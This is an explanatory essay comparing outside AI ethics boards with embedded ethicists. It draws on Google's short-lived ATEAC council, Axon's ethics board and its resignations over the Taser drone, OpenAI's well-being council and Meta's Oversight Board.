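# Outside AI ethics boards and embedded ethicists: the cases of Google's ATEAC and Axon

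## Outside boards and embedded ethicists: what they are and how to judge them

A company that wants ethical advice on its artificial intelligence (AI) products has two main ways to get it. It can appoint a board of outsiders, often academics, lawyers and campaigners, and bring its plans to them, or it can place ethicists in the teams that build the products. Outside boards have a troubled history. Google announced an advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, in April, before it had met. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun weapon, kept its board for several years, until nine of its members, a large majority, resigned in June 2022 over a plan to mount Tasers on drones.

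### Three arrangements

An outside ethics board is a group of non-employees whom a company appoints to advise on the ethics of its products. The members usually keep their own jobs and spend limited time on the board.

An embedded ethicist works as a member of a development team from the start of a project. Some universities also use "embedded ethics" to mean ethics modules in engineering courses, a use that *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* distinguishes from this one. The standard text on embedding ethicists in development teams is *Embedded ethics*, a 2022 proposal for medical AI by Stuart McLennan and colleagues. They describe a practice in which ethicists and technical staff talk regularly throughout development, formally or informally, and return to the same problems as the design changes.

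A central ethics team consists of company staff who advise many product teams on ethics without belonging to any of them. Its work differs a good deal from that of an embedded ethicist, though people often group the two together as "in-house ethics". A central team of six people covering forty products, for example, must choose which ones to review, and often hears of a product only when its developers contact them. An embedded ethicist works on one product and attends the meetings where the team decides how to change it.

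The difference also affects how far we can trust the evidence, because most of what is known from industry concerns central teams. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had one called Responsible AI. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an essay from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that Chloé Bakalar, a political theorist from Princeton, joined the team in 2019 and helped turn ethical concepts into checks that engineers could carry out. According to the essay, Meta broke up the team in 2023 to develop its large models faster, and ethics review became a formality. Tencent competes with Meta in AI, so the essay's harsher judgements call for some caution. The essay also describes Bakalar's early role at Facebook as embedded, although she belonged to the central team, which shows how loosely people use these terms.

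Most writing in favour of embedding comes from research projects, many of them medical. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* is a toolbox for healthcare AI research. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* comes from the 4D PICTURE project, whose ethicists run empirical studies, join scientific meetings and train their colleagues. The forerunners were also research programmes. The Human Genome Project paid for work on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, and the Center for Neurotechnology kept a dedicated ethics team for ten years. Methods that worked in a research consortium with a grant and a publication plan may not work in a product team with a launch date and competitors.

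Industry may have more embedded ethicists than the literature suggests. Big technology companies hire ethics experts into their AI engineering teams, according to *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, a 2023 paper, but few people have called them embedded ethicists. A search for "embedded ethics" will therefore find hospitals and universities but miss some of the companies.

### Advisory and binding bodies

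A body is advisory if the company is free to reject its recommendations, and binding if the company has committed to carrying out its decisions. Google's council and Axon's board were both advisory, and ethicists employed by a company nearly always are too.

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, set up an advisory body in October 2025. The announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), names researchers in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction who are to advise the company and ask it questions. It also makes clear that their role is only advisory: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

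In the month the council launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026 and the members unanimously opposed it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age checks. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to all three groups, so the council's advice may have had some influence even though OpenAI was free to ignore it, but outsiders can't tell how much. The council was still in place after the first weeks of the dispute. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related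 work* (2026), from late February, mentions it as a partner in designing a new safety feature.

The usual example of a binding body is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It judges content already online and does not review products in development, so it is only partly comparable to the boards at Google and Axon. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes its rulings on cases as "binding decisions that Meta must implement". This obligation comes from Meta's own commitment, not from a statute.

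A ruling of 17 September 2026 shows what the Oversight Board can and cannot make Meta do. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerned a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person had reported it, but no human at Meta had reviewed it. When the board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label. A majority of the board found that it was hate speech against refugees, and Meta had to take it down. The same majority thought Meta's rules for labelling deepfakes were inadequate and wanted heavier penalties for accounts that keep sharing them. The board could only recommend these changes, and Meta must reply to a policy recommendation but need not adopt it, as Quartz explained in May 2026.

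Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decision on a single video with some 5,000 views, but the board can only advise it on the policy that governs all the others. This arrangement was still in place on 20 October 2026, when the board's co-chairs published a statement on Meta's handling of election content. The statement mentioned Brazil's elections and an Instagram account called "No Kings".

### Five questions for any arrangement

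An ethics body's influence depends only partly on whether it is a board and whether its advice is binding. Five other questions also matter: When does it see a product? What information does it get? Can it stop the product? What may it say in public? What happens to someone who dissents? An invented company can illustrate all five. It sells ambulance services a program that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency.

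Suppose the company's outside board first sees the program a month before launch, when two cities have already signed contracts. The members can ask for better training of the call handlers, but they can hardly ask whether a machine should rank emergency calls at all, which was still an open question a year earlier. The case for embedding ethicists starts from this problem. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard (2025) complains that companies often hire ethicists to review AI products that are already built. OpenAI's council had a similar problem, because the chief executive had announced adult mode about three months before the January briefing.

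Early access does little good without the facts, and outsiders depend heavily on what a company chooses to show them. Suppose a company tells its board that its program ranks 94 per cent of calls correctly. An engineer knows that the figure falls to 70 per cent for callers with a strong foreign accent, but nobody has told the board. Its advice may be sensible given what it was told, but it won't account for the program's poorer performance with those callers. The researchers in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* go to the regular team meetings and, where they can, work in the same building, so that they learn the technical details and the team's habits at first hand.

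The power to stop a product comes in degrees. If a company's central ethics team writes a memo saying a product is not ready, the launch has to wait when the release procedure requires the team's signature. If the procedure only requires the product manager to consider the memo, she can read it and launch anyway. Most embedded ethicists have no veto, and some forgo one on principle. Tigard recalls telling developers in his early projects, "We're not here to police you". That attitude probably gets ethicists invited to meetings, but it also means that an embedded ethicist whom the team overrules needs someone with more authority to turn to. If the company has named no such person, the ethicist in effect has no way to stop the product.

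Suppose the members of the outside board have signed a confidentiality agreement. They advise against selling the program in cities where many residents speak English as a second language. The company sells it there anyway, with a brochure that mentions review by an independent ethics board. The brochure is accurate, but the members may not tell anyone that they advised against those sales. Meta's board has far more freedom. It publishes its reasons, and in the deepfake case it also published the views of members who disagreed with the majority, some of whom did not think the video was hate speech. The public learned of the OpenAI council's objection to adult mode through a newspaper report. Employees, whether embedded or central, normally owe their employer confidentiality and can say very little publicly.

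Dissent is riskier for an embedded ethicist than for an outside board member. A professor who resigns from the board over the accent problem loses a modest fee but keeps her university salary. The ethicist on the team raises the same objection with the manager who will write his annual review, in front of colleagues whose bonuses depend on the launch. Even if nobody threatens him, he has reason to put his next objection more gently.

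A whole board can also suffer for dissent if the company funds it. Meta finances the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back what it has already paid in, but it can decline to pay in more. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, board co-chair Paolo Carozza writes that the money now lasts through 2028. Funding after that is uncertain. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Meta had cut the funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts and was sending the board fewer cases. They attributed this to budget pressure and changed priorities, and nothing in their account suggests that Meta was punishing the board for any ruling. But members who know that Meta may not renew the funding have a reason to avoid annoying the company, whether or not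 anyone there intends that.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethics bodies or principles to look responsible without changing what is built. The term follows "greenwashing", and critics apply it to both arrangements. They say that well-known outsiders on a board lend the company their reputations while the company does as it planned. They also say that an ethicist who joins a team takes on its goals and ends up improving the details of a product whose purpose nobody has questioned.

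Some statements by supporters of embedding strengthen the critics' case. Tigard promises businesses guidance that "doesn't so much constrain" as fit into their existing workflows, and calls the approach a competitive advantage. The 4D PICTURE ethicists concede in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* that analysis so close to daily research may leave more fundamental questions unasked, such as those about the growing influence of big technology companies on health care. Such questions can be missed even when everyone acts in good faith.

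To prove the charge in a given case, a critic has to show that the company takes public credit for its ethics arrangement and that its products are the same as they would have been without it. Press releases are usually enough to show the first. The second is more plausible if the company alone chose what the ethicists saw and kept contentious projects from them, if launch dates never moved, or if the company closed the body after its first serious objection. The charge is weaker if dated design documents show a feature before and after the advice, if the company dropped a product at real cost, or if it published a list of the recommendations it rejected, with its reasons.

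The number of recommendations a company has responded to proves little, because a response can be a refusal. Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Better evidence would be how many it carried out and what changed for users when it did. OpenAI's adult mode is harder to interpret. OpenAI consulted its council late, which fits the charge, but it then gave up the feature, which counts against the charge. Staff and investors were also objecting, so the council may not have been the reason.

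Embedded ethicists pose the opposite difficulty. One who talks a team out of a bad idea in its second week leaves no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether she succeeded or had nothing to do. A lack of visible conflict is therefore weak evidence of ethics washing in their case, and a fair judge would need to see the team's internal records.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, joined from Meta in August 2025 and had left by the end of July 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) links her exit and several other prominent ones to mounting safety concerns. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and Kanchwala's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) found that OpenAI had named no successor. According to iFeng's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026), OpenAI replied that no single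 person or team owns AI ethics there, because several research teams share it as part of building the models.

There is a respectable argument for that position. A participant in a seminar that Tigard describes warned that once a company has an ethics specialist, everyone else can decide the subject is not their job. 波波夫 draws the opposite lesson, that dedicated oversight disappears when responsibility is spread across the company. OpenAI's statement is compatible with either outcome. It would be much more convincing if the company could name the people in those research teams who have the time and authority to object, and point to a model that was changed because one of them did.

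## Appointing an outside board: Google's council of 2019

Before a company consults an outside board, it has to decide what the board is for, who sits on it and how much weight its advice will carry. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) groups these decisions under responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The paper covers boards of employees as well as outside boards. It draws on only a handful of real boards, and there is little evidence yet about which designs work, so its recommendations rest mostly on argument.

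### Five design choices

A board can advise the company's directors on strategy, such as whether to work with the military. It can oversee the release of products and research papers, help assess the risks of a particular system, or check whether the company's way of managing risk works. It can also interpret the company's published ethics principles in disputed cases and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points at which to intervene. They are more cautious about involving the board in risk assessment, because the company's own teams may take less care if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

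The main legal choice is between a board inside the company and one outside it. Employees on an inside board get information more easily and know how the company works, but managers can disband the board at will and make work difficult for members who oppose them. An outside board can be a separate legal entity whose contract obliges the company to follow its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board is set up roughly this way. Meta finances a trust, which funds a second company that contracts with the members. Few firms are likely to give up so much control. A simpler option is to hire outside members individually as advisers.

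The initial appointments are the most important membership decision. The directors can make them or set up a formation committee, which the paper often recommends because the job takes time and expertise. If the board then chooses its own later members, the company can't gradually fill it with friendlier people. Most boards have ten to twenty members. A larger board can handle more cases. A smaller one reaches agreement more easily, but any one member's conflict of interest does more harm. An advisory board benefits from senior members because managers are more likely to listen to them. Highly controversial members can put off other candidates and damage the board's credibility. The company should not be able to remove members for the positions they take.

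A board that needs a very large majority may never decide anything, and one that meets only when the company calls it can't respond to an emergency. It matters more whether the board's decisions are binding. Binding decisions are more likely to change what a company does, though a company that defies them faces nothing worse than liability for breach of contract. An advisory board depends on other kinds of pressure. It can publish its advice, its members can resign, and employees may take its side.

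The last choice is how to provide the board with resources. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as Meta's trust, to direct payments from the company. Good information is harder to secure than funding, because managers may leave things out, send them late or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise boards to build relationships with a few trusted employees and to check sources against each other.

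### Google's council, from announcement to dissolution

Google's council grew partly out of employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse images and could have made drone strikes more accurate (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles.

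On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The council was to consider hard questions that arose under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

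Five of the eight members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, a specialist in language processing; Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher. William Burns was a retired American diplomat who ran a foreign policy think tank. Dyan Gibbens headed Trumbull, a company working on automation and data in energy and defence. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

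Walker left most of the five design choices open, at least in public. He named subjects for the council to discuss but did not say at what stage it would see a policy or product. He also did not explain how Google had chosen the eight members or what it would do if they objected.

Acquisti withdrew that weekend. He wrote on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for him to work on fairness and inclusion in AI, and he declined to say more. Schuett and colleagues call this a protest against how Google had set up the board, which goes further than what he said publicly.

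On Monday 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. They cited her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination on grounds including sexual orientation and gender identity, and accused her of hostility to trans people and immigrants. They wrote that Google, by choosing her, showed that its idea of ethics "values proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans people".

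In the letter, the employees also argued that AI's harms fall unevenly and follow older patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions about it (extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*). *Google Workers Want Ultra-Conservative off AI Council* (2019) quotes some of their examples, including AI that fails to recognise trans people or to "see" women of colour. On this view, James was a bad choice even for a council that wanted a wide range of opinion, because she opposed legal protection for some of the people AI was most likely to harm.

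Google defended James's appointment on the grounds of "diversity of thought". The letter attributes the phrase to the person who took credit for the appointment, and calls it "a weaponization of the language of diversity" (quoted in Boing Boing, *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation*, 2019).

The number of signatures soon rose from about 170 to about 2,500. Most reports describe the signatories as Google employees, but according to a Heritage Foundation commentary, they included people at universities and other companies. The Boing Boing writer had also signed and invited readers to do the same. The number of Google employees who signed may therefore have been somewhat lower than 2,500, though it was clearly large.

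Gibbens's appointment also drew objections. She worked on unmanned systems and defence, and Google's staff had fought the company over drone imagery the year before. The open letter, however, called only for James's removal.

On 4 April Google ended the council, which had never met. In a note added to the original announcement, the company wrote that ATEAC could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

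James replied in the Washington Post with *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019). She writes that she had hoped to offer a conservative perspective and test her thinking on people who disagreed with her. She found it odd to be called a bigot as a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. At twelve she was one of about two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She argues that her colleagues on the council had lost the chance to question her about any contradiction between her policy views and her acceptance of every human being.

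Her complaint about name-calling deserves consideration, as does her point that a council of people who agree with each other learns little. But she doesn't discuss the Equality Act or the argument about who bears the harms of AI. She also welcomed the invitation because Heritage was worried about reports that Google's search results disadvantaged conservatives, and she took her appointment as a sign that the company meant to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. The petitioners thought a seat on the council amounted to Google's endorsement of her views. Both readings were possible because Google had said so little about the members' role.

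### What the council would have done

Bryson, who had intended to stay on, gives the most detailed account of Google's plans in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. Google told her it wanted people who knew things the company didn't, differed from each other in many ways, and would say exactly what they thought, but who were also willing to listen and change their minds. She guessed that Google had deliberately picked outspoken and controversial people.

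If she is right, James's appointment was deliberate, and a formation committee using the same criteria might well have chosen her too. Publishing the criteria would have let people debate them before the dispute over James began, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied the petitioners, who objected to her views.

At the first meeting, the members were to spend a whole day on a "stress test" of a proposed policy on face recognition. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as from their posture, their laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet. The Google staff she spoke to seemed deeply worried about what the technology could do. She believes that everyone was less safe without the council, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf people attacked it.

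This is the view of a member who liked the project, and she concedes that nobody will ever know how well it would have worked. In Google's favour, her account establishes that the face recognition policy was still a proposal, so the council would have seen it early enough to change it. But she also writes that Google never intended the council to have executive control, and she objects to calling it an ethics board because its members were meant to bring many kinds of knowledge.

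### What went wrong and what critics predicted

Soon after the council ended, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out that Google had announced the members without explaining how it chose them or what it hoped they would achieve. She thought the discussion might have gone differently with more context. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute also wanted companies to publish their selection criteria.

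Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, called it "a huge mistake" not to tell members whom they would be working with. Bryson's account qualifies this slightly, since an email "finally revealed" the other names to her, but she was busy and put off looking them up. Even so, people who lend their reputations to a board need to know who else is on it before they accept. The company also needs them to know, because someone who learns the names early can decline in private, whereas Acquisti withdrew in public four or five days after the announcement.

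Other criticisms concerned whether the council would be effective. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change products that engineers revise continually. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that ethics boards are "nobody's day job". Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness argued that the group needed authority to reject projects. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left an AI company over its part in Project Maven, was harsher. She told O'Brien and Lerman, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that companies setting up oversight with no power to restrain them seemed to be "doing it for the press of it all".

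These predictions were reasonable. If face recognition took up a whole day, the council could have examined perhaps four subjects that thoroughly in a year, and Google could have rejected its advice on every one. But the predictions were never tested, because the council never gave any advice. ATEAC is good evidence that a badly explained appointment can destroy a board within days, but it is no evidence that an advisory board which meets four times a year is useless. Showing that would require a board that lasted long enough to be overruled, such as Axon's.

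The council's lack of power may still have contributed to its collapse. The public had no advice or decisions to assess, so it could judge the council only by its list of members. If Google had promised to publish each recommendation with the company's response, for example, James's critics would at least have known how much influence she would have.

### The council inside Google

Google already had a separate internal review council that could stop products. *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reported on the council just after ATEAC ended. In December 2018, Google had described it as a group of senior executives who decided the most difficult cases under the AI Principles, including those that affected several products. A staff team made the initial assessments. By then Google had completed more than 100 reviews and had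 decided to hold back a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

The executives could refuse a project because they ran the company. But they were also responsible for its profits, and outsiders could not check their reasons for approving one. Walker presented ATEAC as a complement to this internal structure. That arrangement is sensible if the outsiders' objections reach the executives and require an answer, but Google never said publicly that they would.

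### OpenAI's council on well-being

When OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, it avoided some of Google's mistakes. It had consulted many of the members informally earlier in the year, and the full council met in person the week before the announcement. The members' expertise also closely matched the subject. Their mandate is to help define healthy uses of AI, through regular check-ins and meetings on topics such as how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive situations. The announcement does not give the council a right to review products before launch.

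OpenAI has followed some of the advice. By its own account, individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and helped shape the messages sent to parents when a teenager may be in distress. The company had already chosen to build the feature and wanted help doing it well.

The planned erotic "adult mode" was a harder test because the members opposed the feature itself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had told them it meant to go ahead despite their concerns. In early March 2026, a few weeks before it shelved the plan, OpenAI still insisted that the feature was coming.

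By then OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. Its age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults, which would mean some 12 million of its roughly 100 million underage weekly users. The Next Web reported that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. It suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The investors saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to the company's reputation.

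One sign of the council's possible influence is that OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding on the feature. The council's members had warned about similar effects. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) appeared.

OpenAI's council on AI and well-being started with eight members, including some from Stanford and Oxford, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health. A later version of OpenAI's announcement, still dated 14 October 2025, lists six members, none from either university, and does not explain the change.

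## Putting products before an outside board: Axon and the Taser drone

Axon's board lasted four years and changed several products before the company overrode it. It is therefore a better test of what an advisory board can do than Google's council, which never met.

### How the board worked

Axon sells police forces Tasers, body cameras and software for storing evidence. It set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018. *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, with backgrounds in computing, law, civil liberties and policing. Their job was to advise on AI products that Axon was considering or developing, but they had no power to approve or reject them. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested and ratified others.

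Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some because they would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Government Technology's *If Facial Recognition Comes to Body Cameras How Will Government Respond*, 42 organisations and individuals wrote to the new board in April 2018 about the direction of Axon's products. Among them was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, which wanted the board to accept that some products are "categorically unethical to deploy". But one of EFF's lawyers, Jennifer Lynch, later joined the board.

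The full board met twice a year, usually for two days, and a subcommittee held calls in between. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended. Members could take $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, supported the board by running the meetings, doing research and producing the reports from 2019 to 2022, according to its *Axon AI Ethics Board* page. The centre's founder, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and at one time chaired it.

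The non-disclosure agreements covered products in development. Board members could discuss a product freely once Axon made it public, but not if Axon dropped it before then. Outsiders may therefore never have heard of the board's most complete successes.

In return, Axon committed in a set of operating principles to, among other things, involve the board at the earliest possible stage of a new product. In 2019 the members called Axon "fastidious" about keeping these promises. The company's disclosures were so extensive that they took up a great deal of the board's time.

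### What the board changed

In 2018 Smith described face recognition as "under active consideration". In June 2019 the board advised against using it on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough. It wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across races and genders before it would consider whether such cameras could be ethical. It also wanted evidence of benefits, and an open democratic decision in any place that adopted the cameras. Axon agreed not to develop face matching, given the state of the technology at the time.

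The board does not deserve all the credit for Axon's decision to ban facial recognition on its body cameras. In *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*, the ACLU of Northern California points out that California's legislature was then considering a bill to prohibit the technology on police body cameras, and that Massachusetts had its own bill. Axon may have given up something it would soon have been unable to sell in those states.

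The board shaped Axon's licence plate readers after the company had already decided to sell them. Its second report, in October 2019, called for regulation of the whole industry. The next year Axon adopted nearly all the board's recommendations for Fleet 3, an in-car camera system that reads plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The same update describes a tool that let the public capture social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. The board worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, and Axon disconnected the tool from its evidence-gathering platform.

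Most of this record comes from the board and its staff, who had an incentive to judge their own work favorably. But Axon did drop or change real features. The members also admit that Axon rejected their advice on some other occasions, without saying which.

### The review of Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop Project ION, a Taser module that police could mount on a drone or robot. The members spent more than a year reviewing it. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by nine former members and two Policing Project lawyers, describes the review in detail.

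The board began by choosing one use case. Some members thought uses such as controlling protests or patrolling the border deserved no further discussion. The most persuasive use was against an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. A Taser 7 cartridge reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually have to be closer to hit reliably, so they may shoot such a person with a gun instead. A Taser on a drone could get close without putting an officer at risk.

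Next the members designed a pilot with every safeguard they thought it needed before voting on it. That way everyone voted on the same proposal, instead of supporting or opposing the drone based on whatever rules they imagined for it.

The main safeguards were these:

- The drone would carry no lethal weapon, and a human would make each decision to fire. An operator could not give it a standing order to fire at anyone holding a gun.
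- The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the law and the force's policy.
- Officers would have to be at the scene and, unless it endangered them, able to see both the drone and the suspect.
- The police force would need authorisation from legislators. One member thought an internal policy was enough.
- The drone would record every incident from start to finish, and a public report would follow each use.
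- Axon would vet its customers and disable the product if they misused it. The board discussed selling ION as a service, which would let Axon cut off a force at once.

The members also wanted to know whether giving police Tasers leads them to use force more often. Axon agreed to pay for a literature review by a social scientist, which found only three studies that offered evidence of cause and effect. In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10 per cent after officers received Tasers. Officers used Tasers in place of milder force or no force, and did not fire their guns any less. Force incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. In a Las Vegas study, officers used Tasers in place of intermediate and more serious force, but they were in a training exercise and faced no danger.

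In the British study, officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers. The researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random, so the more aggressive officers may have signed up first. Most British police also carry no guns, so Tasers have less lethal force to replace. The evidence gave neither side of the board much to rely on. The version of the review that Friedman and colleagues cite also dates from December 2022, after the vote.

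### The vote

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. All twelve members called the decision difficult.

The minority started from the fact that American police had shot dead more than a thousand people in the preceding year. They thought a remote Taser could reduce that number substantially and that the safeguards dealt with enough of the risks to justify a trial in a few cities. Some of them considered the requirement of democratic authorisation particularly important.

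The majority accepted that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to build in safeguards, but they doubted that the police would follow them. A policy needs enforcement, which many forces lack. American courts often shield officers from lawsuits through a doctrine called qualified immunity, and when officers do lose, their employers almost always pay. Vetting customers has limits too, because a force's staff changes. One study found that in any given year Florida's police agencies employed nearly 1,100 officers whom another force had fired.

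Their objections apply more to what would follow a pilot than to the pilot itself. The board had designed the pilot for an ideal police force, but the United States has some 18,000 forces of very uneven quality. If the pilot went well, Axon would want to sell the drone widely, and competitors might offer versions with fewer controls. A pilot does not commit a company to a general release, but the board was only advisory and could not have stopped one.

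Some members also distinguished between countries. In the latest year for which the board had figures, police killed eleven people in Germany and three in England and Wales, so a weapon meant to replace police gunfire would be much less useful there.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it had begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. Fortune (2022) describes drones that would sit in school ceilings inside casings like smoke detectors. After a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained pilot would fly them remotely, and cameras in the school would help the pilot find the gunman.

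The board had briefly discussed school shootings but never evaluated the Taser drone as a response to them. Its rules required officers to be at the scene, which a remote pilot would not be, and it had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Members also doubted that the drone would work, since many mass shooters wear body armour and a drone can't open doors, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

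Axon's press release, which UAS Vision reprints, disclosed that a majority of the board had voted to advise against proceeding, and asked the board to reconsider in light of the shootings. The company had also told the members about the announcement shortly beforehand. They objected strongly, and Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting them. The members considered this a breach of the promise to consult them. They have a good case, because telling a board what the company is about to announce gives it no chance to advise.

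Nine of the twelve members resigned. Their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) acknowledges that they had always known their role was only advisory and that Axon might run the pilot against their advice. They left because Axon had rushed ahead with a much broader plan and bypassed them. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had voted for it, which supports this explanation.

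Accounts differ on whether Axon paused the project before or after the resignations. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS (2022), Axon halted the project on Monday 6 June, after most of the board had resigned. But Axon gave its statement to Reuters on Sunday 5 June, according to the Reuters report in Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), and Friedman and colleagues cite a post by Smith on Axon's website with the same date. The nine members published their joint statement the next day.

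The pause came a day before the formal announcement of the resignations, but Axon already knew of them. Wael Abd-Almageed, one of the nine, had told Reuters that they were leaving, and in his Sunday statement Smith regretted that some members had "chosen to withdraw". The resignations could well have caused the pause. Smith attributed it to "feedback", which could also include wider public criticism.

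### Smith's case for the drone

Smith compared the drone to a sprinkler system. He argued that fires killed 3,500 people in the United States in 2020 and firearms killed 45,222, yet only fire protection is standard in every modern building. He said the only real answer to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that a drone able to disable the attacker within 60 seconds would be safer. Axon promised that a human would make every decision to use force and take legal responsibility for it.

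In a later reply to shareholders who wanted the project ended, Axon estimated that a better handheld Taser could reduce fatal police shootings by about 40 per cent. It added that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of such shootings, and that the two devices together might prevent up to 72 per cent. Axon based these figures on its own analysis of a Washington Post database, and did not answer when The Markup asked how it had done the analysis.

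These estimates concern shootings by police, so they support the narrow use that the board had studied but are not evidence for drones in schools. The 57 per cent counts cases in which a drone could have been used. It is much harder to show that the drone would have arrived in time, hit its target and stopped the person. Chicago's officers fired their guns no less often after they received ordinary Tasers. Still, even a small fraction of Axon's figure would mean many lives saved, which is why the minority wanted a trial.

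Axon's urgency is harder to defend, because a product that was years away could have waited a few weeks for the board. The company's release promised a working prototype in 2023 and a finished product in 2024. After the resignations, Smith admitted that his company's passion had led it "to move quickly" and said the date was "not an actual launch timeline", Police Magazine reported.

### How long the influence lasted

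The former members published their report on ION in January 2023. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, so they limited themselves to product details that Axon had already made public. They could discuss the drone because Axon had announced it.

Axon had not given up the idea of a Taser drone. In April 2023 it wrote about adding "less-lethal robotic payloads" in the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesman told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale. By April 2025 Axon was offering police tactical teams Sky-Hero's indoor drones to look inside buildings before officers entered, according to DRONELIFE (2025). Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in April 2026, describes Tasers and drones as separate products and lists no armed drone, so Axon was apparently still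 not selling one four years after the pause.

Face recognition returned sooner, on 3 December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon's body cameras with about 50 officers. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, the software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and with another of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. Officers on patrol were not told of any matches, which trained staff reviewed later.

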